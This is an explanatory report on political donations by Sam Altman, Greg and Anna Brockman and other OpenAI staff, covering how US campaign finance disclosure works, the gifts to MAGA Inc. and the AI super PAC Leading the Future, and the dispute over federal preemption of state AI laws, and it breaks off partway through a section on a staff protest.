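# Political donations by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and other OpenAI executives

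## How does political money in US federal elections appear in public records?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president and co-founder. Altman gave $1 million to Donald Trump's 2025 inaugural fund. Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, and another $25 million to Leading the Future, an AI industry super PAC, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. The gifts draw attention partly because of their timing. The federal government is deciding how far states may regulate AI, and OpenAI executives are among those who have argued that differing state rules would hold back innovation, according to CNN's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*.

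### Where a rich donor can give

Public records show more about some political donations than others, depending on who receives them. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces federal campaign finance law, publishes reports from candidates' campaigns, party committees and political action committees (PACs, groups that raise money to influence elections). Presidential inaugural committees also report the donations they receive to the FEC. Tax-exempt advocacy groups may barely appear in the FEC's records.

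Donations to a candidate's own campaign have the lowest limit, which the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists as $3,500 per election for an individual donor. The primary and the general election count separately, so a donor can give each candidate $7,000 over the cycle, according to *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) on Inside Political Law, the law firm Covington's blog. The Supreme Court struck down the cap on one person's total giving in *McCutcheon v. FEC* in 2014, so a donor may give $7,000 to as many candidates as they like. Campaigns must list the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives more than $200 in an election cycle, and House and Senate campaigns file reports at least every quarter.

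Party committees can take more. Each party has three national-level committees: the national committee, the Senate campaign committee and the House campaign committee. Each may accept up to $44,300 a year from one person for general use, plus up to $132,900 a year for each of its special accounts. All three may keep one account for headquarters buildings and another for recounts and other legal proceedings, and the national committee may keep a third for the presidential nominating convention. State and local party committees may take a combined $10,000 a year from one person. The national-level committees report monthly, and anyone can search gifts to the special accounts by donor on the FEC's *Browse data* pages.

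A super PAC may raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions to spend on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must identify donors who give more than $200 in a calendar year, in the same way a campaign identifies its donors.

An inaugural committee pays for the events around a president's swearing-in, and gifts to it are not campaign contributions. According to the FEC's *Inaugural committee reports*, the gifts have no size limit and can come from corporations but not from foreign nationals. Within 90 days after the ceremony, the committee must report the name and address of every donor of $200 or more, along with the date and amount of the gift. It doesn't have to list employer or occupation, so readers need another source to learn who a donor works for. The Trump Vance Inaugural Committee filed at its deadline in April 2025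 and reported nearly $245.3 million, about 60% of it from more than 130 seven-figure donations, according to KION, a California television station.

The last channel is the 501(c)(4) group, an advocacy organisation named after a section of the tax code that may do some political work as long as politics is not its main purpose. Donors may give it any amount, and it usually need not name them. It files a public tax return each year that shows its total revenue but not its donors' names. If it passes money on to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the group as the donor, and public records normally don't show who gave the money to the group. Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules, uses the common label "dark money" in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) for groups that spend on elections without disclosing their sources.

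### What could happen to $25 million

A donor with $25 million to give in the 2025–26 cycle could legally give a little over $2.1 million of it to one party's three national committees. Each year, the committees can take a combined $132,900 from the donor for general use ($44,300 each) and another $930,300 through their seven special accounts, for a total of $1,063,200.

| Channel | How much of the $25 million it could take | What the public would see |
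| --- | --- | --- |
| One candidate's campaign | $7,000 | Name, employer, occupation, date and amount, usually within a few months |
| One party's national committees | About $2.1 million | The same details, spread over ten accounts, in monthly reports |
| A super PAC | All of it | The same details, between a few weeks and seven months later |
| An inaugural committee | All of it | Name, address, date and amount, by the 90th day after the ceremony |
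| A 501(c)(4) group | All of it | Usually nothing that names the donor |

A donor who gave the maximum to one candidate in each of the 435 House districts would spend only $3,045,000. Anyone who wants to put $10 million or more into a midterm election therefore realistically has to choose between a super PAC and an advocacy group. The practical difference between them is whether the donor's name becomes public.

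The super PAC Leading the Future told NOTUS that, together with affiliated super PACs and nonprofit advocacy groups, it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers the super PAC alone from mid-August to the end of that year, lists $50.3 million in receipts. Some of the roughly $75 million difference may appear in the affiliated super PACs' own reports, and some may be double-counted, because Leading the Future gave $10 million to other political committees. But the nonprofits need not publicly name the donors of any money they received directly.

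### MAGA Inc. and its two accounts

Journalists generally call MAGA Inc. a super PAC, and it works like one for a donor of $25 million, but legally it is slightly different. *Who funds MAGA INC.?*, from the donation tracker PaidForPolitics, uses FEC data and lists it as a hybrid PAC, with a limited account that can give to campaigns and an unlimited one for independent advertising.

The FEC's *Registering as a Hybrid PAC* describes what each account is for. The unlimited account may take any amount from individuals, companies, unions and other committees. It pays for independent expenditures (messages for or against a candidate, made without that candidate's involvement), other advertising that mentions federal candidates, and general voter drives. The limited account may give money to candidates, but contributions to it are subject to the ordinary limits, which are $5,000 a year for an individual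 donor. This arrangement goes back to *Carey v. FEC*, a 2011 federal district court case. According to the FEC's training material (2026), the court held the contribution limits unconstitutional for money that pays for independent expenditures, provided that the committee keeps it in a separate bank account.

So at most $5,000 a year of a very large gift to MAGA Inc. could ever reach a candidate as a direct contribution.

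The hybrid form also makes the filings easy to misread. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025, lists zero on every contribution line. The whole $176.9 million is on line 17, "Other Federal Receipts", a line whose printed examples are dividends and interest. The committee tagged its donors' entries "non-contribution", which means that the money was for the unlimited account, not that the donor made a loan or expected the money back. Leading the Future put its donors on the ordinary contribution line, so gifts of the same size and purpose can appear under different headings depending on the recipient.

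### Reading an entry

For example, the Leading the Future report lists Greg Brockman's name, his employer (OpenAI), his occupation ("President and Co-founder"), the date the committee received the money (12 September 2025), the amount ($12.5 million), and his total for the year so far (also $12.5 million). The receiving committee's name is at the top of the page.

Anna Brockman is listed directly below, with the same date and amount. The FEC's rules produce two entries even when a couple thinks of the money as a single gift. Under the FEC's *Joint contributions*, a committee that receives one cheque from two people must treat them as separate donors, and a campaign splits the sum equally unless they say otherwise. Spouses also have separate limits under the ordinary rules, even if only one of them has an income. Readers have to add the two entries together to find what a couple gave. News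 reports often do this without saying so. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) credits the whole $25 million for MAGA Inc. to Greg Brockman, whereas NOTUS credits the couple.

Anna Brockman's entry lists "information requested per best efforts" instead of an employer and occupation. Committees use this phrase when they have asked a donor for those details and do not have them. The FEC lets users search for donors by employer, name, date, amount or recipient. An employer search for "OpenAI" would find Greg Brockman's $12.5 million but miss her contribution. Searching by employer can help find donors a researcher hadn't thought to look up, but it is a poor way to total what a company's leaders and their families have given.

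Adding up every line can also produce a total that is too high. Leading the Future listed $25 million from a company of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, with the note "partnership attribution". Those last two entries only show whose money the $25 million was. Adding all the donor lines gives $75.1 million, but the committee received $50.1 million from donors.

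### Why a gift can take months to appear

Committees report money by the date they receive it. A pledge, even a public one, therefore doesn't appear in the records until some of the money arrives, and each instalment appears separately. This matters particularly in AI politics, where a group may announce commitments well before it receives the money.

The public must then wait for the PAC's next report. In a year without a general federal election, a PAC may file only twice, by 31 July and by the following 31 January. Leading the Future received the Brockmans' money on 12 September 2025 and filed on 30 January 2026, 140 days later. A gift made on 1 July can legally go undisclosed for seven months. The delay comes from the filing schedule, as the FEC must publish reports within 48 hours of receiving them.

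The delay is shorter in an election year. MAGA Inc. filed monthly in 2026, and in its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January it disclosed a $5 million gift received 28 days earlier. But the last regular report before the election of 3 November 2026 covered only the period up to 14 October, so a donor who gave to a super PAC on 15 October could still expect to stay out of the record until voting was over. Spending late in a campaign becomes public sooner than donations do, because committees must report late advertising within a day or two. In late 2026, PaidForPolitics could trace MAGA Inc.'s outside spending up to 29 November, while its figures for money raised still stopped at 14 October.

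### Companies that sell to the government

A federal contractor may not give to any federal candidate, party or political committee. The FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)* confirms that this includes super PACs and hybrid PACs. The ban applies to a company's money but not to the personal money of the people who run it. It covers firms that are bidding as well as those with a signed contract. The ban begins when the agency requests proposals or negotiations start, whichever is earlier, and lasts until the work is complete or negotiations end, whichever is later. It does not apply to state and local elections.

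For a company, the ban covers only its own funds. Its officers, employees and stockholders may give from their personal assets within the ordinary limits. An AI company with a federal contract therefore cannot donate to MAGA Inc., but its president can lawfully give $25 million. An individual who personally holds a federal contract may not give at all, although that person's spouse may.

The law already bars federal contractors from giving to federal candidates or super PACs. A company's pledge not to make those donations while it is a contractor therefore carries less weight than a pledge that also covers state races or advocacy groups working on policy.

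### What federal preemption means

The policy dispute behind much of this giving is about federal preemption, where federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes valid federal law prevail over conflicting state law. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it preempts. Courts can also find preemption that Congress did not specify, for instance where a company could not obey both federal and state rules.

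For AI, the main distinction is whether Congress replaces the state rules or only removes them. If a state requires developers of the most capable models to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, Congress could write its own requirement and forbid states to impose a different one. Developers would then have a single rule to follow, and the public would still get a plan, though perhaps a weaker or stronger one than the state required. Much would depend on whether the federal rule was a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which does not.

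Under a moratorium, by contrast, Congress would bar the states from enforcing their AI rules, usually for a set number of years, without adopting rules of its own. In the same example, nobody would have to publish a plan until the moratorium ran out or Congress passed something else. Supporters can argue that the pause gives Congress time to write a national law, and opponents that it removes the pressure to write one. Two people who say they favour preemption may therefore want quite different things, so a statement of support means little unless one knows which version it refers to.

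A president cannot bring about either result alone. An executive order is a binding instruction to federal agencies, and the president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to issue it. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that, in CNN's words, "seeks to block states from enforcing their own AI rules", but it did not void any of those rules. Such an order can direct the Justice Department to sue a state, or direct agencies to put conditions on grants where Congress has left them room to do so. It can also ask an agency to write a regulation, which can preempt state law if Congress has given the agency the power to make it. Without such a regulation, a state's AI law stays in force until a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or the state repeals it.

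## What have Sam Altman and OpenAI's other executives given?

Sam Altman gave almost entirely to Democrats until October 2024. Since then he has given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and much smaller sums to at least six Republicans in Congress. Among OpenAI's other senior executives, only Greg Brockman is known to have made large federal donations.

### Altman's record as a Democratic donor

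Altman is a former registered Democrat who gave mainly to liberal or progressive candidates, according to Massoglia (2025) in *Money in Politics Roundup*, a briefing from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that supports stricter campaign finance rules. His biggest year as a Democratic donor was 2020, when he gave more than $700,000 (The Daily Dot, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman only donated to two senators in 2023*). Most of that went to Senate Majority PAC (which works to elect Democrats to the Senate), the liberal group AB PAC, and Joe Biden's joint fundraising committee with the Democratic Party. He gave to Biden only in the last month before the election, after giving to the presidential campaigns of Kamala Harris, Cory Booker, Jay Inslee, Elizabeth Warren and Andrew Yang.

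The Daily Dot reported the gifts up to 2023 in the table below, and Massoglia reported the later ones, except for the gift to Mark Warner, which Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found in FEC data.

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Rep. Patrick McHenry (Republican) | $2,700 |
| Late 2020 | Joe Biden's presidential campaign | More than $100,000 |
| 2020, whole year | Mainly Senate Majority PAC, AB PAC and the Biden Victory Fund | More than $700,000 |
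| 2022, whole year | All federal recipients | About $224,000 |
| June 2023 | Biden's re-election | $200,000 |
| 2023 | Democratic National Committee | $41,000 |
| 2023 | Democratic parties and committees in 39 states | $41,000 in all |
| 2023 | Sens. Maria Cantwell (Democrat) and Kyrsten Sinema (independent) | $3,300 each |
| October 2024 | Sens. Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn (Republicans) | $3,300 each |
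| Announced December 2024 | Trump's inaugural fund | $1 million |
| 2025 | Sens. Thom Tillis and Mike Rounds, Reps. Brett Guthrie and Darin LaHood (Republicans) | The legal maximum each |
| 2025–26 | Sen. Mark Warner (Democrat) | $7,000 |

The Daily Dot puts Altman's 2023 total at just under $300,000, but this may count some money twice. The $200,000 for Biden reached the Biden Victory Fund on 14 June 2023 in two transfers of $100,000, according to RICentral's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman has donated $200,000 to Biden campaign*. The fund is a joint fundraising committee, which divides each gift between the candidate and party committees, so the two $41,000 sums could be shares of the same $200,000.

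Even without those two sums, Altman gave Democrats over $1.1 million across 2020, 2022 and 2023, slightly more than the inaugural gift and the listed Republican donations combined.

### Who received the smaller gifts

Altman's donations to individual members of Congress since 2023 are small, but most of the recipients had some influence over AI policy. Cantwell chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Sinema belonged to the Senate's AI caucus. Altman gave Cruz the same amount a year later, and Cruz succeeded Cantwell as chair in January 2025. Cruz and Blackburn both became central to the 2025 dispute over a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, though Altman gave to them before that dispute began.

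The 2025 recipients differed on AI policy. As Massoglia notes, Guthrie chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee and backed the moratorium, and Tillis was the only senator who did not vote to remove it from the budget bill. LaHood had pushed for action against Chinese competitors of American AI firms, while Rounds belonged to a bipartisan Senate working group on AI. Altman also reportedly hosted an AI-themed fundraiser in March 2025 for Warner, who has introduced bills to regulate AI and promoted investment in it. The pattern is at least as consistent with a donor wanting to be heard by whoever handles AI legislation as with one converting to the Republican Party.

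Mission Local mentions only the Warner gift in its account of Altman's giving from January 2025 to June 2026. The four gifts to Republicans that Massoglia lists would add at most $28,000, at $7,000 each.

### The $1 million for Trump's inauguration

In 2016 Altman said on Twitter that he was voting against Trump, whom he called "unfit to be President" and a threat to national security. Axios' *OpenAI's Altman responds to Dem letter demanding he explain Trump donation* (2025) mentioned the post when senators questioned his gift to Trump's inauguration.

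OpenAI confirmed on 13 December 2024 that Altman would give $1 million of his own money to Trump's inaugural fund. ABC News' *OpenAI's Altman will donate $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund* reports his statement that Trump "will lead our country into the age of AI" and that he was eager to help America stay ahead. Meta had disclosed a corporate gift of the same size the day before, and Amazon was planning one. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, gave personally, as Altman did.

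Altman also had a reason, not mentioned in his statement, to want good relations with the new administration. Elon Musk, an early OpenAI backer, was suing the company and had asked a judge to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit business. Trump had just chosen Musk to help run an effort to cut federal spending and regulation. Altman said at the time that he was "not that worried" about Musk's influence, and no public evidence links the donation to the lawsuit.

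The inaugural committee's April 2025 FEC filing disclosed Altman's $1 million donation, according to Al Arabiya's *Trump inauguration raised record $239 million* (2025). KVIA, a Texas television station, counted him among the people who had given that sum personally. Massoglia describes it as Altman's largest direct political contribution. In July 2025 the Trump Vance Inaugural Committee (2025) amended its report to show net donations of $240.6 million, of which Altman's gift was about 0.4%.

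Tools for Humanity, which Altman co-founded and chairs, gave a larger sum, $5 million, to MAGA Inc. a week before the inauguration. Massoglia found no other contribution by the company in federal filings. Those filings don't show who at the company made the decision, so it would be wrong to count the money as Altman's personal giving, but it would be misleading to leave it out when describing his connection to pro-Trump money.

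### The senators' letter and Altman's reply

On 17 January 2025, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Michael Bennet wrote to the chief executives of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Uber about gifts to the inaugural fund, according to *Warren, Bennet Question Big Tech CEOs on Million-Dollar Gifts* (2025), a press release from Warren's office. In the letters to Amazon, Apple and Google, which Warren's office (2025) published, the senators said they suspected the donors of trying to "avoid scrutiny, limit regulation, and buy favor", and listed the federal investigations each donor's company faced. For OpenAI, they cited a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into harm to consumers and a Securities and Exchange Commission inquiry into whether the company had misled investors.

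Altman posted on X the letter he had received and wrote, "funny, they never sent me one of these for contributing to democrats." Warren was one of the Democrats he had given to, during the 2020 presidential race. He added that the questions confused him, because the donation was personal and his company had not made a decision.

Altman had a point about some of the senators' questions. They asked when "your company" had decided to contribute, although their letters to the other firms described his gift as personal. But they also asked why he made the gift, a question that applies equally to an individual. OpenAI's spokesperson answered in general terms, telling Axios that Altman believed Trump would lead the country "during a pivotal moment for AI" and looked forward to working with him. In their letters to Amazon, Apple and Google, the senators asked more pointedly whether company officials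 had discussed the donations with Trump's transition team. An answer to that would have been better evidence of a bargain than the size or date of any gift.

On the day after the inauguration, Altman joined Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres. The Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises corporate influence on government, lists both the event and Altman's $1 million donation among his ties to the administration. The announcement shows that Altman had access to the president very early, but it is weak evidence that the donation bought that access, because a president has other reasons to appear beside people promising an investment of that size.

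### What Altman said about political money in 2026

By July 2025 Altman was calling himself "politically homeless" (Lutz, 2025, *Sam Altman slams Democratic Party, declares himself 'politically homeless'*). In June 2026 he met Vermont senator Bernie Sanders in Washington. Sanders had just proposed that the public take a 50% stake in AI companies such as OpenAI, according to Cappelletti and Kim (2026) of the Associated Press.

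After the meeting, on 3 June 2026, Altman told reporters he did not plan to donate in the midterms. Sina Finance's Chinese newsflash *OpenAI首席执行官称自己不打算为2026年美国中期选举捐* (2026) gives the fullest version of his remarks. He sympathised with the industry donors who had promised large sums, and argued that people should hold OpenAI to the same standard as its competitors. He said OpenAI had to be able to fight back if those competitors combined their money against it. He also said he wanted the rules to change and money to leave politics.

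Altman did not name the competitors in those remarks. Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, is the most likely one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given $1 million the month before to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules.

Altman's statement described his plans but doesn't accurately summarize the whole election cycle, because he had already given to Warner, Rounds, Guthrie and LaHood, who all held seats that were up in 2026. Mission Local's figures stop at June 2026, so they don't show whether he kept to the plan afterwards. According to those figures, his known donations to midterm candidates were tiny compared with the Brockmans' $50 million.

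In October 2026, Altman told Politico that the AI industry's political spending was clearly not working, according to *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), InoSMI's Russian translation of the interview. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, described the remark as an admission of failure.

The general election results a month later gave him some support. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, as did the South Carolina candidate who was the groups' biggest general election bet. Public First, which had spent on the other side, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. The losses don't prove that the money had no effect, since candidates lose for many reasons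 and the spending may have influenced lawmakers who were never at risk of losing.

### Other executives and staff

Transformer, a news site about AI policy, tallies OpenAI employees' donations in selected AI-related races. Greg Brockman's gift to Leading the Future makes up $12.5 million of the $12.6 million total. The tally lists no donations from any other top executive, including Chris Lehane, Jason Kwon, Fidji Simo, Sarah Friar and Mark Chen, who have held OpenAI's senior posts in policy, strategy, applications, finance and research.

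People missing from the tally may still have donated. It omits even Altman's $7,000 to Warner, so it could easily miss similar gifts by others. It would also miss gifts from board members outside the company, who would normally list a different employer.

Lehane's known contribution was advice. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that he was among the people who advised on setting up Leading the Future and its affiliates. Unpaid advice like this does not appear in a search for donors.

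Lower-ranking employees have given more visibly, and mostly to the other side of the AI regulation debate. Mission Local found that 16 of them gave a combined $86,000 to Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who had championed a state AI safety law. Leading the Future's network spent $6 million opposing him. Seventeen employees gave $93,000 to Scott Wiener, the author of a California AI safety bill that OpenAI had opposed. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, a member of the technical staff, gave $200,000 to a group supporting Bores. Two OpenAI workers gave a combined $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group that also backed Bores.

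Those sums are large for employees but small compared with other spending in the contest. Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June 2026, according to the Center for Political Accountability (2026), which tracks corporate political spending. Brockman's single gift to Leading the Future was almost 17 times that. OpenAI's position is that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI", which applies to both the researchers and Brockman, the company's president.

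### The $180 million tally

In September 2026, Campaign Legal Center estimated that AI companies and their leaders had together put more than $180 million into the industry's super PACs and dark money groups for the midterms. It named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies, and Altman, Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the individuals. The estimate gives no separate amount for Altman or OpenAI, so it doesn't show whether either gave a substantial share.

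The donations described above don't include any from Altman to an industry super PAC. His $1 million went to an inaugural committee, and the $5 million from Tools for Humanity went to a pro-Trump group. OpenAI says it has not funded any super PACs. Campaign Legal Center's earlier claim, made when it announced a complaint to the FEC in May 2026, was also narrower. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) said "the leaders of OpenAI" helped fund the Leading the Future network, but did not name the company as a donor.

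The Revolving Door Project reports that OpenAI founded and funded the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, a PAC that promoted a California ballot initiative on children's use of AI. That might explain why the company appears in the tally, but a ballot campaign doesn't fit well with Campaign Legal Center's description of the $180 million as an effort to elect candidates. Gifts to dark money groups are another possible explanation, but public filings could neither confirm nor rule them out.

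## What have Greg and Anna Brockman given, and why?

MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future each received $12.5 million from Greg Brockman and $12.5 million from Anna Brockman on 12 September 2025, for a total of $50 million. Greg Brockman had barely donated to politics before then.

### Small gifts before 2025

Press accounts agree that Brockman gave to Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign but differ on the amount. NOTUS, citing FEC records, reports that his largest earlier gift was $2,700 to Clinton in September 2016. Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming and technology site, reports $5,400 in its summary of a WIRED interview with Brockman. The NOTUS figure is better supported because it has a date and comes from the filings. At the time, an individual could give a candidate up to $2,700 per election, or $5,400 for the primary and general election together, so the larger figure may include a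 second gift or count the same one twice.

In 2018 Brockman gave $2,700 to Patrick McHenry, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and The Trump Admin* (2026). Brockman's half of the $50 million was more than 4,600 times the higher figure reported for his Clinton donation.

### The gift to MAGA Inc.

Greg and Anna Brockman together gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in the second half of 2025, more than any other donor. That was almost a quarter of the $102 million it raised in that period, according to Briefly's *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift*. The next-largest gift that Bloomberg Government names is $20 million from Foris DAX, which operates the Crypto.com exchange.

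Several other donors were also new to giving this much. An NBC News analysis cited by The Independent found that a dozen people gave MAGA Inc. at least $1 million in late 2024 and 2025, more than they had ever given to anyone else in federal politics.

There is no sign of a second gift from the Brockmans. MAGA Inc.'s report for February 2026 lists only interest and $1 million from a trust company in Utah, and Mission Local still put the couple's total for the two groups at $50 million after reviewing filings up to June 2026. Neither source covers the last months of the campaign. By mid-October MAGA Inc. had raised $449.4 million since the start of 2025, so the Brockmans' share had fallen to under 6%.

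### What MAGA Inc. spent the money on

By early 2026, MAGA Inc.'s only election spending had been $1.7 million to help Matt Van Epps, a Republican, win a special election for a House seat in Tennessee, according to the Brennan Center. It spent $210,000 in January and February 2026 and finished February with $312.3 million in the bank.

MAGA Inc. had more than $400 million by the end of July. Iyer, Svitek and Schouten report in *Trump's PAC wades into midterms with $10 million ad buy* that Republicans were growing anxious about being outspent. Trump promised to spend up to $500 million of the outside money he oversees. In early September, MAGA Inc. disclosed $10 million of advertising in the Texas Senate race between Ken Paxton, the Republican state attorney general, and James Talarico, a Democratic state legislator. Fortune (2026) called this the group's first significant spending in a major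 general election contest.

MAGA Inc. later spent most of its direct congressional race money in Texas. PaidForPolitics counts $30.1 million against Talarico and $7.5 million for Paxton, out of $44.1 million in all. Talarico won, and across the 66 general election races with a declared winner, only 1% of the group's $41.3 million in spending went to the winning side.

That is a very poor record, but it covers only part of MAGA Inc.'s spending. The group had spent $308.9 million by 14 October, including at least $264 million on something other than reported advertising for or against House and Senate candidates. That could include transfers to other political groups, other kinds of advertising and running costs. No one can trace the Brockmans' $25 million to a particular race because it was pooled with other donors' money.

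### Brockman's explanation

Brockman gave his reasons on X on New Year's Eve, shortly before MAGA Inc.'s filing made the gift public. He wrote that he had become more politically active to support "policies that advance American innovation" and dialogue between government and the technology industry, according to CNN. He praised the Trump administration for its "willingness to engage directly with the AI community" and its "growth-focused mindset".

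In early 2026, Brockman also told WIRED that he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE* mentions this alongside a September 2025 Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. Brockman presented himself as supporting AI rather than a party.

This reasoning applies more easily to Leading the Future, which exists to elect candidates friendly to the industry, than to MAGA Inc. A gift to MAGA Inc. supports whatever Trump wants to do with it, and its largest known use was an attempt to hold a Republican Senate seat. When WIRED asked Brockman about federal agents' killing of two people in Minnesota in January 2026, he didn't comment directly and replied that "AI is a uniting technology".

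### The argument from timing

Critics see the MAGA Inc. gift as buying influence, and the timing offers some support for that view. On 4 September 2025, Brockman and Altman attended a White House dinner for technology leaders. The Revolving Door Project notes that Brockman thanked Trump there for how "this administration has really embraced AI". MAGA Inc. received the $25 million eight days later. On 11 December, 90 days after the gift and before the public knew about it, Trump signed his order against state AI laws.

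MAGA Inc.'s other dealings make the suspicion reasonable. Trump attended dinners the group held in 2025 that cost at least $1 million a plate, according to NOTUS. Ben Landa, a nursing home owner, gave $5 million in August 2025, and Trump later nominated him as ambassador to Hungary. The Brennan Center points to Paul Walczak, who had pleaded guilty to tax crimes and whom Trump pardoned weeks after his mother gave $1 million. Walczak's pardon application mentioned her political donations.

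But the administration had already sided with the industry on state AI laws before the Brockmans gave anything to MAGA Inc. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan said that federal AI funding should not go to states with burdensome AI rules, and Trump called for a single federal standard when he launched the plan. The December order continued that policy, so the donation isn't needed to explain the order.

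The dinner also probably didn't prompt the Brockmans' political spending. Their support for Leading the Future was public by 26 August, more than a week before the dinner, and both groups received their money on the same day, so the donations seem to have been planned. Brockman didn't need to donate to gain access to the White House either, since he had been a guest there as early as January 2025, for the Stargate announcement.

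A weaker version of the critics' claim could still be true. A donor can reward a president for a policy he already supports and hope to keep him committed to it, and Brockman came fairly close to saying so in a post on X. Showing that the money changed a decision would take different evidence, such as messages linking the donation to the decision or a policy that Trump reversed after the gift.

### Leading the Future and the promised $50 million

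Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised backing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, described it as a campaign against tougher AI laws and the lawmakers behind them. It was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent heavily in selected races to deter politicians of both parties from opposing the industry. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $70 million to Fairshake and similar groups in the previous election cycle, according to the Brennan Center, and they pledged $50 million to Leading the Future.

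Republican strategist Zac Moffatt and Democratic strategist Josh Vlasto run Leading the Future. They also oversee affiliated super PACs for each party and a 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI. Transformer reports that the network spent $10 million in 2025 on a campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws.

Leading the Future said the Brockmans would also give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. The first $25 million arrived in September 2025. In February 2026 the group told The New York Times that the rest would arrive by the end of March, but it still had not arrived by the end of June, as Stan (2026) recounts in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Some accounts count the full pledge as paid. The Revolving Door Project's profile, for instance, says Brockman has given Leading the Future at least $50 million, twice what FEC records show for the couple.

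### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District and lost to Micah Lasher in June 2026.

The race drew a large share of the AI industry's political money. Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept.

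Most of that $21.3 million seems to have been spent supporting Bores. If Mission Local's count of $6 million spent against him is complete, his supporters at Public First spent roughly $15 million. His defeat is therefore weak evidence that Leading the Future's spending works, although *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) counts it as a success for the group. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

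Leading the Future later endorsed the RAISE Act, the very law whose author it had spent millions to defeat.

It was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on those races, and its network reported $34 million in cash, so the Brockmans' missing $25 million doesn't seem to have left it short of money. The Intercept found that the organization had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

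### Chris Lehane's part

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, may have done more than advise on setting up Leading the Future. Transformer reports that people in AI policy circles believe he picked Vlasto to help lead it, and that neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. Lehane told WIRED that he had advised Brockman on his political spending only "in a very general way". OpenAI says he was consulted while the super PAC was being set up and is not currently involved.

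On 3 May 2026 Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a group within the network, texted Transformer that he had four funders and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto rather than with him.

Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president. According to Leamer, Leading the Future funds Build American AI, so some of the Brockmans' money could have reached his group indirectly. Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) group, so public records can't settle the matter.

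### OpenAI's statement of 1 June 2026

On 28 May 2026, Build American AI backed an Illinois AI safety bill but criticised its requirement for outside audits of the most capable models. The same day, Brockman responded to claims that OpenAI was paying for Leading the Future by saying the money came from him and his wife. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting* describes the exchange.

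Four days later, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had not given to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, had no employee-funded PAC, and would be open about any change. It said it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". It added: "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

The denial doesn't cover 501(c)(4) groups or ballot campaigns, such as the California one that OpenAI reportedly funded. It also describes past conduct and leaves room for a change of approach. The statement acknowledges that employees may advise political groups in a personal capacity, but doesn't mention that Lehane had advised this one.

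### The staff protest and the second $25 million

Employees had been pressing for a statement. At a tense meeting in May, they asked Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future, one of them told Transformer. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview of the post on 1 June. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the post and said he disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC.

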